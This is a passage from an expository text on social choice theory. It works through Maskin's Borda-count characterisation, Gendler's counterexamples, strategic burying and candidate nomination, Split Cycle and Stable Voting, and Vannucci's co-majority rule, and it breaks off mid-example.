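Ranking consistency is much weaker than the consistency condition in Peyton Young's 1974 theorem about the Borda count. Young's condition requires that an option that comes first in each of several groups, even in a tie, also comes first in the combined electorate, however the groups rank the other options. Together with anonymity and neutrality, this excludes every rule except those that award points by position. Ranking consistency excludes hardly any rule in use, so modified IIA is what separates the Borda count from its familiar rivals.

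### The proof for three options

Maskin's lecture slides, *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (2024), begin with voters who each hold one of the three rankings in the running example election.

Step 1 shows that A and B must tie when three voters rank A, B, C, three rank B, C, A and three rank C, A, B. Suppose the rule puts A above B. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A on every ballot, neutrality requires the rule to put B above C. But the renaming only redistributes the same three rankings among the voters, so by anonymity the social ranking is unchanged. Renaming again puts C above A. The social ranking therefore has A above B, B above C and C above A, which violates transitivity. Assuming B is above A leads to the same contradiction, so A and B tie.

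**Step 2: only the size of the gap matters.** Voters who rank A, B, C and voters who rank C, A, B all place A directly above B. By modified IIA, a voter who switches between these rankings cannot affect the social order of A and B. The two options therefore tie whenever six of the nine voters hold one of these two rankings. By positive responsiveness, A is ahead if more than six do and B is ahead if fewer do. The Borda count has the same threshold, because six leads of 1 point for A balance three leads of 2 points for B.

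In the running election, 4 + 2 = 6 voters place A directly above B, so any rule that meets the conditions must tie A and B. Seven voters place B directly above C, so by the same reasoning B ranks above C, and by transitivity A ranks above C.

**Step 3: every Borda tie is a tie under the rule.** Now allow all six rankings. For the comparison of A and B, modified IIA leaves only four relevant numbers: the shares of voters who rank A two places above B, A one place above B, B one place above A, and B two places above A. Any profile in which A and B have equal Borda scores is a blend of four simple ones:

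- two-thirds of voters rank A one place above B, and one-third rank B two places above A;
- the same with A and B exchanged;
- half rank A two places above B, and half rank B two places above A;
- half rank A one place above B, and half rank B one place above A.

The rule must declare a tie in each case. This follows from Steps 1 and 2 for the first two, and for the last two because swapping the names of A and B changes nothing relevant.

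Ranking consistency applies only to social rankings without ties, so it cannot directly extend the tie between A and B to the blend. Maskin changes a small share of the ballots in each piece so that every piece yields the ranking A, B, C. Ranking consistency then puts A first in the blend. Small changes the other way put B first. As the changes shrink to nothing, continuity requires that A rank at least as high as B and B at least as high as A, so they tie.

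**Step 4: the rule always gives the same ranking as the Borda count.** Suppose A had the higher Borda score in some profile but the rule ranked B at least as high. If we lower A relative to B on enough ballots to make their scores equal, positive responsiveness requires the rule to rank B strictly above A, which contradicts Step 3.

### Finite electorates and rules that are not the Borda count

Step 3 requires changing an arbitrarily small share of the ballots, which is impossible in a real electorate. With nine voters, the smallest possible change is one ballot in nine. Maskin assumes a continuum of voters, one for every number between 0 and 1, and left open whether the theorem holds without it. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) showed that the theorem holds with finitely many voters if continuity is replaced by a new condition,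 that the rule must not be overly sensitive to a small change in voters' preferences.

Maskin first thought his theorem did not need ranking consistency, and he left the condition out of his draft *Arrow's IIA Condition, May's Axioms, and the Borda Count* (2020). The mathematician Gabriel Gendler then showed in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) that this version fails for three options, by constructing rules that satisfy the draft's conditions but are not the Borda count.

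Gendler divides the voters into two groups. The first contains everyone who ranks the options A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B, and the second contains everyone with one of the three remaining rankings. The rule calculates the Borda lead of A over B within each group, multiplies it by 2 plus that group's share of the electorate, and adds the results. Ballots from the larger group therefore count slightly more. The rule satisfies modified IIA because the gap between any two options on a ballot shows which group the voter is in. For example, everyone who ranks A directly above B is in the first group, and everyone who ranks A two places above B is in the second.

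Suppose there are 31 voters in two camps. In the first camp, 19 voters place A directly above B and 8 rank B, C, A, so A leads B by 19 − 16 = 3 points. In the second, all 4 voters place B directly above A, so B leads A by 4 points. The Borda count therefore ranks B above A by one point. Gendler's rule gives the first camp a weight of 2 + 27/31 and the second a weight of 2 + 4/31, a ratio of 89 to 66. A's weighted lead in the first camp (89 × 3 = 267) is larger than B's in the second (66 × 4 = 264), so Gendler's rule ranks A above B.

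Nobody would recommend this rule for an actual election, because it makes a ballot's weight depend on how many other people's rankings run in the same cyclic order. Ranking consistency also excludes this dependence, because merging two groups of voters changes the sizes of the camps and therefore the weights. The example still shows that, with three options, modified IIA and May's conditions do not single out the Borda count on their own.

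In *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024), Gendler proved that with four or more options and any finite number of voters, the only rules that satisfy unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity and neutrality are the Borda count, the reversed Borda count, and the rule that always declares a tie. Weak Pareto rules out the last two. This is because on each ballot the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C equals the gap between A and C. A fourth option adds many more ways to split one gap into two, and the rule has to give transitive results for all of them. So Maskin's two most technical conditions, continuity and ranking consistency, matter only when there are exactly three options or infinitely many voters. To reject the Borda count for four or more options, one has to reject modified IIA or deny that a rule should treat all voters alike and all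 options alike.

### Burying rivals and adding similar candidates

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that voters can sometimes benefit from casting a false ballot under the Borda count. An obvious way to try is to *bury* a strong rival to their favorite by ranking it lower than they honestly would. The rival loses one point for each place it drops.

In the example election, A and B tie with 10 points each. If one of the four voters who rank A, B, C submits A, C, B instead, B drops to 9 and A wins alone. But this lie is risky, because if all four voters do this, B drops to 6 and C rises to 11, so C, their last choice, beats A by a point.

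Maskin's 45/55 example can also be read as a case of burying. Suppose the honest rankings are x, y, z for the 45 and y, x, z for the 55, so that y beats x by 155 points to 145. If the 45 submit x, z, y instead, x beats y by 145 to 110. Their ballots cannot be distinguished from those of voters who strongly prefer x to y, so a rule that rewards strong preferences rewards them too. If the 55 anticipate this and submit y, z, x, y wins with 110 points, but z, which all 100 voters honestly rank last, comes second with 100, ahead of x with 90.

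Parties can get the same result without any dishonest voting by adding candidates, much as the organiser of the drinks reception added wine and spirits to the list. Suppose only x and y are standing, and y is winning by 55 votes to 45. The party behind x nominates a similar candidate, z, whom everyone ranks directly below x. Voting sincerely, the 45 now rank x, z, y and the 55 rank y, x, z, so x wins by 145 points to 110. With k such extra candidates, x beats y if x's supporters exceed 1/(k + 2) of the electorate. One extra candidate is therefore enough for any group larger than a third to win, and eight are enough for any group larger than a tenth. The other party can respond by adding a candidate w whom everyone ranks directly below y. The ballots become x, z, y, w and y, w, x, z, and y is back in front by 210 points to 190. The result then depends on which party can field more candidates.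 Arrow's condition was supposed to prevent this kind of agenda manipulation.

Maskin says that modified IIA rules out spoilers, which seems to contradict the example, but he defines spoilers narrowly. By his definition, z spoils the election for y if y beats x when everyone ranks z last, but x beats y when some voters move z to the top. That describes a candidate who takes votes from a similar one, as Rubio does from Kasich, and the Borda count is immune to it. In the nomination example, z is in the middle on the 45 ballots and helps a similar candidate instead of hurting one. It is still a spoiler in the ordinary sense, because y would have won without it. Marginal Revolution's conclusion that the Borda count both measures intensity and avoids spoilers is therefore too strong. Any rule that treats an option in the middle as evidence of a strong preference gives people a reason to nominate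 options that will be ranked there.

Maskin's best reply on strategic voting is to compare the Borda count with other rules. In *Elections and Strategic Voting*, a lecture on joint work with Partha Dasgupta, he reports that majority rule is in one sense less vulnerable than any other reasonable rule that satisfies IIA. Without IIA, majority rule and the Borda count are jointly the least vulnerable. Rules are compared by the kinds of electorate in which voters cannot gain by lying. Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi found that the Borda count is strategy-proof if voters can hold or submit only the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The successful lie in the running election, A, C, B, is not one of these rankings. Saari, according to Marginal Revolution, also places the Borda count among the rules least open to manipulation by some reasonable measures. Maskin also argues that asking voters directly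 how strongly they feel would lead to more exaggeration than asking them for rankings. These are good reasons to doubt that the Borda count is unusually vulnerable to strategic voting, but they concern voters, not parties, and the nomination example works even if every voter is honest.

In *How to Improve Ranked-Choice Voting and Democracy* (2022), Maskin favours majority rule for elections, and he does not recommend the Borda count for choosing presidents. In his 2024 paper he accepts that intensity of preference may have no place in politics, but he considers it central to welfare economics, where the options are policies. Economists comparing policies have no parties trying to pad the list, but they still have to decide whether two versions of the same tax count as one option or two. Under the Borda count, that decision can change which policy comes first.

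## Split Cycle: weakening independence and transitivity together

The Borda count keeps Arrow's complete and transitive social ranking but relaxes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A designer could instead keep IIA and relax transitivity, since picking a winner requires only an option with nothing ranked above it. But theorems from the late 1960s and 1970s show that rules of this kind replace the dictator with people who can block decisions. These theorems are better grounds for pessimism than majority cycles, because they apply even to rules that never produce a cycle.

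### Oligarchies

Transitivity is easier to doubt for ties than for strict preferences. Someone who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar may be indifferent between each cup of coffee and the next in a long series, each with one more grain, but not between the first cup and the last. The philosopher Frederic Schick suggested that social indifference need not be transitive either. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written by 1969, Gibbard (2014) showed that allowing intransitive social indifference still leaves a dilemma "as embarrassing as Arrow's".

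If only society's strict preferences have to be transitive and Arrow's other conditions stay in place, the rule is an oligarchy. Its members get their way whenever they agree, and each has a veto, which means that if a member ranks x above y, society never ranks y above x. Gibbard called this a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right of any deputy in the old Polish parliament to block a measure.

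Step 1 of Arrow's proof shows that a group that is nearly decisive for one pair is decisive for all pairs. It still holds because it uses only the transitivity of strict preferences. Let G and H be any two decisive groups, and let the voters have these rankings.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both G and H | x, y, z |
| Only in G | z, x, y |
| Only in H | y, z, x |
| In neither | z, y, x |

Society ranks x above y because everyone in G does, and y above z because everyone in H does, so it ranks x above z. Only the voters in both groups rank x above z, so the overlap of G and H is itself decisive. The overlap cannot be empty, because society would then have overruled a unanimous preference for z over x. Repeating the argument for every decisive group leaves a smallest one, the oligarchy, which all the others contain. If ballots have no ties and society ranked y above x when a member of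 the oligarchy preferred x, the voters who preferred y would form a decisive group without that member, which is impossible.

A rule that treats all voters alike has to put everyone in the oligarchy, so it ranks x above y only when every voter does. The voters in the nine-voter election disagree about every pair of options, so A, B and C all tie.

### Vetoes and supermajorities

A weaker requirement is that strict social preferences never form a cycle. With a finite list of options, this guarantees that at least one option has nothing ranked above it. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb showed in 1977 that such a rule must give some groups of voters a veto if it satisfies IIA, treats options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. In Holliday and Kelley's version, if there are m options and we divide the voters into m or fewer groups in any way, at least one group has a veto.

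To see why, divide nine voters into three groups of three and suppose that no group has a veto. Then for each group, there is a case in which all three members rank x above y but society ranks y above x. Society would still do so if all six other voters ranked y above x, since extra support cannot hurt y. By IIA, and because the rule treats options alike, those six voters can outvote the three on every pair. Now suppose the groups rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Six voters prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A, so the social preferences form a cycle. To avoid this cycle, at least one group must have a veto, and if the rule treats voters alike, any three voters have one. A strict social preference then needs at least seven of the nine votes.

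In the running election, a quota of seven keeps B's 7–2 win over C and turns the other two comparisons into ties, so A and B remain as possible winners. But the formula for quota rules in Ingham's argument implies that, with m options, a quota rule prevents cycles in every profile only if x needs more than (m − 1)/m of the votes to rank above y. As the number of options grows, smaller groups can therefore block a decision.

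| Number of options | Share of votes needed | Votes needed out of 9 | Votes needed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 66.7% | 7 | 667 |
| 4 | more than 75% | 7 | 751 |
| 5 | more than 80% | 8 | 801 |
| 10 | more than 90% | 9 | 901 |
| 20 | more than 95% | 9 | 951 |

A small club that values unanimity might accept such thresholds, but Holliday and Kelley rightly call them impractical for most elections.

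When there are at least as many options as voters, each voter can be a group of one, so some individual has a veto. A country with millions of voters and five candidates doesn't meet that condition, but Holliday and Pacuit (2021) point out in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* that IIA can also apply across elections with different lists of candidates, so that x fares the same against y on a short list as on a long one. Someone who has a veto when there are as many candidates as voters then also has it when only two candidates stand.

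### Why weakening IIA alone is not enough

In 1987 the economist Nicholas Baigent studied the opposite compromise, keeping a complete and transitive social ranking but relaxing IIA slightly. Under his condition, weak IIA, if each voter orders x and y the same way in both of two profiles, society must not rank x above y in one and y above x in the other, but it may tie them in one of the profiles. Baigent proved that any social welfare function that satisfies weak IIA and weak Pareto gives some voter a veto. Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly later found that the theorem needs at least four options, not three as Baigent had assumed.

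Only one voter can have this power, so the rule cannot treat voters alike. Suppose two voters had a veto, the first ranking x, y, z and the second z, x, y, and suppose everyone else also ranked x above y. Since the first voter prefers y to z, society must rank y at least as high as z. Since the second prefers z to x, society must rank z at least as high as x. By transitivity, society ranks y at least as high as x, which contradicts weak Pareto because every voter ranks x above y.

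Baigent's theorem does not apply to the Borda count, because the Borda count violates even weak IIA. In the running example, it ranks A above C by 10 points to 7. If every voter moves B to the bottom, C leads A by 14 to 13, although no voter has changed their ranking of A and C.

### How Split Cycle works

The philosophers Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit relax both requirements at once with a rule they call Split Cycle. It has two steps.

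1. In each majority cycle, find the win or wins with the smallest margin.
2. Discard those wins after checking all the cycles. Every majority win that remains counts as a defeat.

The winners are the undefeated options. In the running election, A beats B by a margin of 3, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 1. Split Cycle discards C's win over A because it has the smallest margin in the cycle. A defeats B and B defeats C, so A is the only undefeated option and wins.

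Split Cycle always leaves at least one option undefeated. If every option were defeated, we could trace the defeats back from option to option until we reached one we had already visited. These defeats would form a majority cycle, but Split Cycle discards the weakest win in every such cycle, so they could not all be defeats. Steve Eppley in 2000 and Jobst Heitzig in 2004 had described much the same method on an internet mailing list about voting.

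Split Cycle violates IIA. Suppose all nine voters keep their order of A and C but move B to the bottom. Four now rank A, C, B and five rank C, A, B. Voters still prefer C to A by 5 to 4, but there is no longer a cycle, so C defeats A and wins. In the original profile, C did not defeat A despite the same 5–4 majority.

Under Split Cycle, unlike the Borda count, moving B in the voters' rankings cannot reverse the result between A and C. As long as five of the nine voters prefer C to A, A cannot defeat C, because one candidate can defeat another only if a majority prefers it. B's position affects only whether C's majority is large enough for C to defeat A.

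### The argument against IIA

Holliday and Pacuit argue that IIA is mistaken, not just inconvenient. Suppose two voters rank A, B, C and one ranks B, A, C. Majorities prefer A to both rivals and everyone puts C last, so A ought to defeat B. Now suppose the voters instead rank A, B, C; C, A, B; and B, C, A. Each voter's order of A and B is unchanged, but the majority preferences now form a symmetrical cycle. If A defeated B here, a rule that treats voters and options alike would also have B defeat C and C defeat A, leaving no winner. IIA requires the same verdict on A and B in both profiles, so it prevents A from defeating B even in the profile without a cycle.

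A defender of IIA can reply that two-thirds of the votes should not be enough to defeat B, since quota rules avoid cycles by requiring more. This reply is consistent, but it makes B eligible to win because of a cycle that has not occurred. Holliday and Pacuit have the stronger argument, at least in elections that have to produce a result.

John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn defended IIA by proving it equivalent to a condition about single ballots. If one voter swaps two neighbouring options, only the social comparison between those two may change. Holliday and Pacuit reply that one swap can create a cycle. When the rankings are A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B, A defeats both rivals. If the second voter swaps A and C, the result is a majority cycle with equal margins, so A no longer defeats B, even though no voter has reordered A and B. Patty and Penn do not find IIA compelling for elections,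 but they think it is more persuasive when one decision-maker combines several criteria.

The same objection applies to Maskin's modified IIA. Suppose six of nine voters rank A, B, C and three rank B, C, A. A has a majority of first places and there is no cycle, but Maskin's conditions force A and B to tie. Maskin could answer that the three voters who put C between B and A probably prefer B to A more strongly than the other six prefer A to B. Whether that answer succeeds depends on whether a ballot should measure strength of preference.

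Holliday and Pacuit replace IIA with a condition they call Coherent IIA. Suppose x defeats y, and the profile then changes without altering any voter's order of x and y. If the change affects the margins only by removing other options or shrinking the margins between other pairs, x must still defeat y. Such changes can weaken or remove cycles but cannot strengthen them.

They prove that Split Cycle is the most decisive rule that satisfies Coherent IIA and five more familiar conditions:

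- the rule treats voters alike and options alike;
- some option is always undefeated;
- a defeat survives if every voter is replaced by two voters with the same ranking;
- in a two-candidate election, extra support never costs a candidate a win;
- adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings changes nothing.

"Most decisive" means that if x defeats y under any rule meeting these conditions, x also defeats y under Split Cycle. The running election shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose that C defeated A under such a rule. If A's margin over B then shrank from 3 to 1 and B's margin over C from 5 to 1, C would still defeat A by Coherent IIA. But the cycle would now be symmetrical, so A would have to defeat B and B would have to defeat C, leaving no undefeated option. The conditions about doubling the electorate and adding opposite rankings ensure that suitable ballots exist for this argument.

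### The advantage-standard model

Holliday and Kelley generalise the idea with what they call the advantage-standard model. Society ranks x strictly above y if and only if

Advantage(x, y) > Standard(x, y).

The advantage depends only on how voters rank x against y, while the standard depends on everything else in their rankings. The advantage of y over x is the negative of the advantage of x over y, and the standard is never below zero, so x and y cannot each rank above the other. Holliday and Kelley compare the standard to the one for calling someone tall, which depends on who else we have in mind.

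For Split Cycle, the advantage of x over y is x's margin over y. The standard depends on the chains of majority wins that lead from y back to x. Each chain has a smallest margin, and the standard is the largest of these smallest margins, or zero if there is no such chain. In the running election, each comparison has one such chain.

| Comparison | Advantage | Chain leading back | Standard | Result |
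|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | B beats C by 5, C beats A by 1 | 1 | A defeats B |
| B against C | 5 | C beats A by 1, A beats B by 3 | 1 | B defeats C |
| C against A | 1 | A beats B by 3, B beats C by 5 | 3 | No defeat |

When all nine voters move B to the bottom, B no longer beats C, which breaks the chain from A back to C. The standard for C against A drops from 3 to 0, so C's margin of 1 is now enough to defeat A.

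Holliday and Kelley prove that a rule fits the model exactly when it satisfies weak IIA and a second condition, orderability. Weak IIA is necessary because x can rank above y only if its advantage is positive. The advantage of y over x is then negative in every profile with the same opinions about the pair, so it never exceeds the standard and y can never rank above x. Orderability requires an ordering of the possible patterns of opinion about x and y, from weaker to stronger support for x, that does not depend on the other rankings. If one pattern is enough to put x above y, any stronger pattern must also be enough when the other rankings stay the same.

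Dodgson's rule violates orderability. It ranks options by how many swaps of neighbouring options on the ballots each would need to beat every rival, with fewer swaps ranking higher. In one 43-voter example, two voters move z above x and two others move x above z. These changes put z ahead of x in one context but x ahead of z in another. No fixed measure of z's advantage over x can account for both results.

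The model covers every rule that satisfies IIA, since the standard can be zero. These rules include majority voting and dictatorship, so fitting the model is not enough to recommend a rule. But the model also covers two established methods for dealing with cycles.

Under the covering rule, which goes back to Donald Gillies in 1959, x ranks above y if a majority prefers x to y and every option that beats x also beats y. The rule's strict preferences are transitive, and no voter has a veto. Narrowing the field in stages also gives the same result as choosing from the whole list at once, which was Arrow's stated reason in 1963 for wanting transitivity. But the rule ranks no option above any other in the running example or in any three-way cycle.

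Nicolaus Tideman's Ranked Pairs (1987) accepts majority wins in order of size and skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the running election, it accepts B over C and then A over B, and skips C over A. A wins, as under Split Cycle. Holliday and Kelley do not complete the ranking by putting A above C, because that would violate weak IIA: if all the voters moved B to the bottom, C would rank above A.

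### An incomplete ranking

Split Cycle does not produce the social ranking that Arrow asked for, because A defeats B and B defeats C, but A does not defeat C. Arrow wrote in 1963 that completeness "simply requires that some social choice be made from any environment". Holliday and Kelley answer that a choice requires only an undefeated option. They also distinguish between judging two options equally good and being unable to compare them, because a group might toss a coin in the first case but keep discussing in the second.

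This is a good answer if the group needs one winner. It is less helpful to a council that wants to rank ten road repairs and carry out as many as its budget allows, because the council needs to know which repairs come second and third.

Split Cycle also lacks path independence. The nine voters elect A if they choose from all three options at once, but C if they vote on A against B first. Holliday and Kelley argue that we should not expect the two procedures to agree. When all three options are available, electing C would be unfair to the supporters of B, which beats C by 5 and loses to A by only 3. If B has withdrawn, they no longer have that complaint. The argument justifies different results when the available options differ, but it does not help a legislature that can vote on only two proposals at a time, because the chair can still choose the order.

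### Choosing among undefeated options

With three options and no equal margins, Split Cycle always leaves exactly one option undefeated. With more options, it may leave several. *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (Holliday, Mossé and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four options, here called W, X, Y and Z. W beats X by 12, X beats Z by 10, Y beats Z by 8, Z beats W by 6 and W beats Y by 4. The margin between X and Y is smaller and doesn't affect which options are undefeated.

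W, X and Z form a cycle whose weakest win is Z's over W. W, Y and Z form another, whose weakest win is W's over Y. Split Cycle discards both wins, so W and Y are undefeated.

Holliday and Pacuit compare such outcomes to a tie in a two-candidate election, which nobody takes as proof that democracy is impossible. The comparison is fair when the cycle is symmetrical but weaker here, because the margins all differ and a majority prefers W to Y. A coin toss between the two could elect Y against that majority's wishes.

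Several methods narrow the choice further. Ranked Pairs and Simple Stable Voting both elect W in this example. Simple Stable Voting goes through the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest and elects x from the first pair x, y in which x would win if y were removed. It uses the same procedure to decide who would win the smaller election. W against X fails, because Y would win without X. The next three pairs also fail. W against Y succeeds, because W has the smallest loss among the three options left without Y.

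Holliday and Pacuit had conjectured that Simple Stable Voting always picks one of Split Cycle's undefeated options when no two margins are equal, and extensive computer searches had found no exception. Holliday and colleagues proved the conjecture for up to six options, but used a program that solves large systems of logical constraints to find a counterexample with seven. The full version, Stable Voting, requires the winner to be undefeated, and groups have used it in hundreds of online elections. According to *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026), finding its winner is a problem with no known fast general method, which matters when there are many options but not when a committee is choosing among five.

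Narrowing the choice can also mean violating a condition that Split Cycle meets. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022) added two conditions to the earlier six and proved that Split Cycle is the only rule that meets all eight. The first is that a majority win outside any cycle must count as a defeat. The second is that if y does not defeat x, adding a voter who ranks x above y cannot make y defeat x. Ranked Pairs violates the second condition, as do Beat Path and River, two other methods that select from Split Cycle's undefeated options.

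The advantage-standard model helps to explain the difference. A new voter who prefers x to y reduces y's margin over x by one. Under Split Cycle, one ballot can lower the standard that y's margin must exceed by at most one, so if y did not defeat x before the new ballot, y does not defeat x after it. Under Ranked Pairs, one ballot can lower the standard by much more, so adding voters who rank a candidate first can make that candidate lose.

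### Spoilers and insincere ballots

The most serious objection to a standard that varies with context is that it allows a third candidate to affect the comparison between two others, which IIA was supposed to prevent. If opinions about B can decide whether C defeats A, someone may be able to change the result by nominating B or misreporting opinions about B.

Split Cycle prevents some of the manipulation that affects the Borda count. Under the Borda count, the party behind x could win by nominating z, which everyone ranked directly below x. Under Split Cycle, y still wins after that nomination, because y beats both x and z by 55 to 45 and there is no cycle.

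Holliday and Pacuit prove a more general guarantee. If x would be undefeated without z, and a majority prefers x to z, then x remains undefeated when z enters the race. z cannot defeat x, because defeat requires a majority. By Coherent IIA, any other option that defeated x with z in the race would also have defeated x without z.

The 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, illustrates the problem. Instant runoff voting elected the Progressive Bob Kiss, although majorities ranked the Democrat Andy Montroll above each of the other candidates, including Kiss. If the Republican Kurt Wright had not run, Montroll would have beaten Kiss. Split Cycle elects Montroll whether or not Wright runs.

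But the guarantee does not cover a newcomer that most voters prefer to x. In the running election, C beats A if only those two stand. When B enters, A wins, although B loses to A. B is therefore a spoiler in the ordinary sense, but the guarantee does not protect C because B beats C by 7 to 2. No rule that follows the majority in two-way contests can prevent this in every election, because whichever option wins a three-way cycle would lose to one of the other two if the third were removed.

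Officials can still do what Arrow wanted in the case of the dead candidate. If B dies after polling day, they can delete B from the ballots and reapply Split Cycle, and C wins just as C would have if B had died earlier. They give up the idea that one social ranking settles the choice from every possible list of candidates. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, calls this "fixity" and argues that Arrow's own case for independence undermines it.

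Changing the winner by nominating new candidates is also harder under Split Cycle than under the Borda count. If C defeats A, a single new candidate can cancel that defeat only by losing to A and beating C, each by at least as much as C beats A. A near-copy of A would not work, because it would also lose to C. When there are more candidates, however, even adding an option that everyone ranks below some other option can change who wins. *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025) reports that Split Cycle, Ranked Pairs and other related methods violate independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives in this way.

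Voters can also create a cycle by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the four voters who submitted A, B, C in the running election honestly rank A, C, B. On honest ballots, C beats A by 5 to 4 and B by 6 to 3, so C wins. If the four instead rank C below B, they produce the running election and A wins. They have not misreported their order of A and C, so under IIA the lie could not have changed the social order of those two. Relaxing IIA makes this strategy possible, but it is risky. If the last two voters turn out to rank C, B, A instead of C, A, B, then B beats both rivals after the same lie, and the four get their last choice.

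## The co-majority rule: ranking all options before the agenda is known

Split Cycle gives up a complete social ranking. Vannucci argues for the "bright side" of Arrow's theorem using rules that keep the ranking complete and transitive but relax independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and weak Pareto. Riker's pessimism depends on the premise that IIA is the only protection against agenda manipulation, and Vannucci disputes that premise.

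Many writers still make that assumption. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper on how engineers should rank outcomes for systems with many interacting agents, warns that without IIA anyone can change the ranking of two outcomes "by adding, removing, or altering irrelevant alternatives". Vannucci replies that judging this claim requires a model of how a group settles its agenda, which Arrow's framework lacks.

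An agenda consists of a set of options and the order in which people consider them. As Arrow argued, transitivity already keeps that order from affecting the outcome, so the model concerns only which options are on the agenda.

### Fixing the agenda before or alongside the rankings

The model begins with a finite set of admissible options that a separate procedure has already fixed. Each person proposes an agenda, which is a subset of these options, and a rule combines the proposals into one agenda. Vannucci compares two ways of fitting the rankings into this process.

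- In the *sequential* procedure, people first fix the agenda and then rank only the options on it.
- In the *parallel* procedure, people rank every admissible option at the same time as they propose an agenda. Officials work out the social ranking of all the options and read off the part that the agenda covers.

In the running example's election, B is a spoiler under plurality voting. Under the sequential procedure, C beats A when only those two are on the agenda, but A finishes ahead of C when B is added, so A's supporters have a reason to propose B. Under the parallel procedure, officials always count first places among all three options, so A ranks above C whether or not B is on the agenda.

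R is the profile of full rankings, and R|C is the same profile with every option outside C deleted. C is an agenda, and D is a larger agenda that includes it. A sequential procedure is safe if it ranks the options in C the same way whether it starts from R|C or R|D. For a parallel procedure, the corresponding test compares the C part of f(R) with itself, so every social welfare function f passes.

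The sequential test leads almost directly to IIA, as in Arrow's case of the dead candidate. If officials can use only opinions about the options in C, and their result must still match the order of those options in the full social ranking, the full ranking must satisfy IIA.

Vannucci's own condition is a little weaker, because it requires only that nobody clearly prefers one of the two orders of C to the other. He proves that IIA is sufficient for this and that a limited version of IIA is necessary. The limited version applies only to profiles where the social ranking matches some person's own, so any change would clearly make that person worse off. He also describes a supposedly safe rule that violates even the limited version. This contradicts the theorem, and the mistake seems to be in the example, because its justification uses full rankings that voters in a sequential procedure never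 submit.

### How little IIA leaves

A designer who chooses the sequential procedure and requires IIA to protect it has almost no rules to choose from. Wilson's theorem of 1972 shows that unless the rule always ranks some option strictly above another, however people vote, it must be a dictatorship, an inverse dictatorship (society always reverses one voter's ranking), or universal indifference (all options always tie). Bengt Hansson had shown in 1969 that only universal indifference remains if the rule must also treat all voters alike and all options alike.

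Hansson's result has a short proof for nine voters. Suppose three rank the options ABC, three BCA and three CAB. All three options must tie, as in the first step of Maskin's proof about the Borda count. These voters split 6 to 3 on each pair, so IIA and equal treatment imply that any two options tie whenever the voters split 6 to 3 between them.

Now suppose the nine voters have any opinions about A and B, but six of them put C below both and the other three put C above both. C then ties with both A and B, because the voters divide 6 to 3 on each pair. By transitivity, A and B tie. By IIA, they also tie in every other profile with the same opinions about A and B. Since those opinions were arbitrary, A and B tie even when all nine voters prefer A. The rule can therefore never rank one option above another.

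Vannucci reaches the same conclusion from weaker assumptions. Instead of equal treatment, he requires that the rule not fix any strict preference in advance and that no one person hold all the influence. If one person's ranking alone can ensure that some option ranks at least as high as another, some group without that person must be able to do the same for some pair of options. Universal indifference is again the only rule that satisfies these conditions and IIA.

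Fixing some preferences in advance leaves a little more room for voting. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (2009) characterises all the rules that satisfy IIA and transitivity when rankings have no ties. With four options, some of these rules always rank a and b above c and d, and order a against b and c against d by any method, such as majority vote. A town that had decided to put two flood defences ahead of two parks could use such a rule, but its voters would decide only the order of the two defences and the order of the two parks.

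### How the co-majority rule works

The parallel procedure is safe for any social welfare function, so its users can choose a rule on other grounds. Vannucci considers a large family of rules, of which the co-majority rule is the most prominent. He and Ernesto Savaglio had developed the underlying theory, which they state in terms of lattices, but the rule itself is simple.

A *cut* is any division of the options into a top group T and the rest. A voter supports the cut if they rank every option in T strictly above every option outside it. For example, a voter who ranks A first, B second and C third supports two cuts, one with only A in the top group and one with both A and B. Society adopts every cut that more than half of the voters support, and ties any options that no adopted cut separates.

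In symbols, let s(T) be the number of voters i such that x Pᵢ y for every x in T and every y outside T. Then

x P y if and only if s(T) > n/2 for some T that contains x but not y.

The rule always produces a complete and transitive ranking. Any two majorities have a member in common, so any two adopted cuts share a supporter. Each person's top groups are nested, since their top option is also among their top two. The adopted groups are therefore nested too, and they divide the options into a first class, a second class and so on.

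Vannucci writes the rule as

f(R₁, …, Rₙ) = ⋂ₛ (⋃ᵢ∈ₛ Rᵢ)*,

where S runs over all the majorities and the star adds whatever comparisons transitivity requires. Pooling the rankings of one majority in this way leaves only the cuts that all its members support, and the intersection collects these cuts from all the majorities.

In the running election, a cut needs five supporters.

| Voters | Ranking | Top one | Top two |
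|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A | A and B |
| 3 | B, C, A | B | B and C |
| 2 | C, A, B | C | C and A |

No group has more than four supporters, so society adopts no cut and all three options tie. If instead two voters rank A, B, C and one ranks C, B, A, two of the three support the cut below A, and the same two support the cut below A and B, so the social ranking is A, B, C.

The rule violates IIA. In the running election, A and B tie. Suppose the two voters who rank C, A, B switch to A, C, B. A now has six first places, so society adopts the cut below A and ranks A above B, even though no voter has changed their order of A and B.

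Such a change can create or break a tie, but it cannot reverse a strict social preference. Society ranks x above y only if a majority does. If voters keep their opinions of x and y, no majority can support a cut that puts y above x. The rule therefore satisfies the weak IIA condition that Nicholas Baigent studied. It also gives nobody a veto, since the other eight of nine voters can impose any ranking they share. By Baigent's theorem, a social welfare function with these two properties must violate weak Pareto when there are four or more options.

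### Ties that override a unanimous preference

Three voters are enough to show the violation.

| Ranking | Top one | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, b, c | x | x, y | x, y, b |
| b, c, x, y | b | b, c | b, c, x |
| c, x, y, b | c | c, x | c, x, y |

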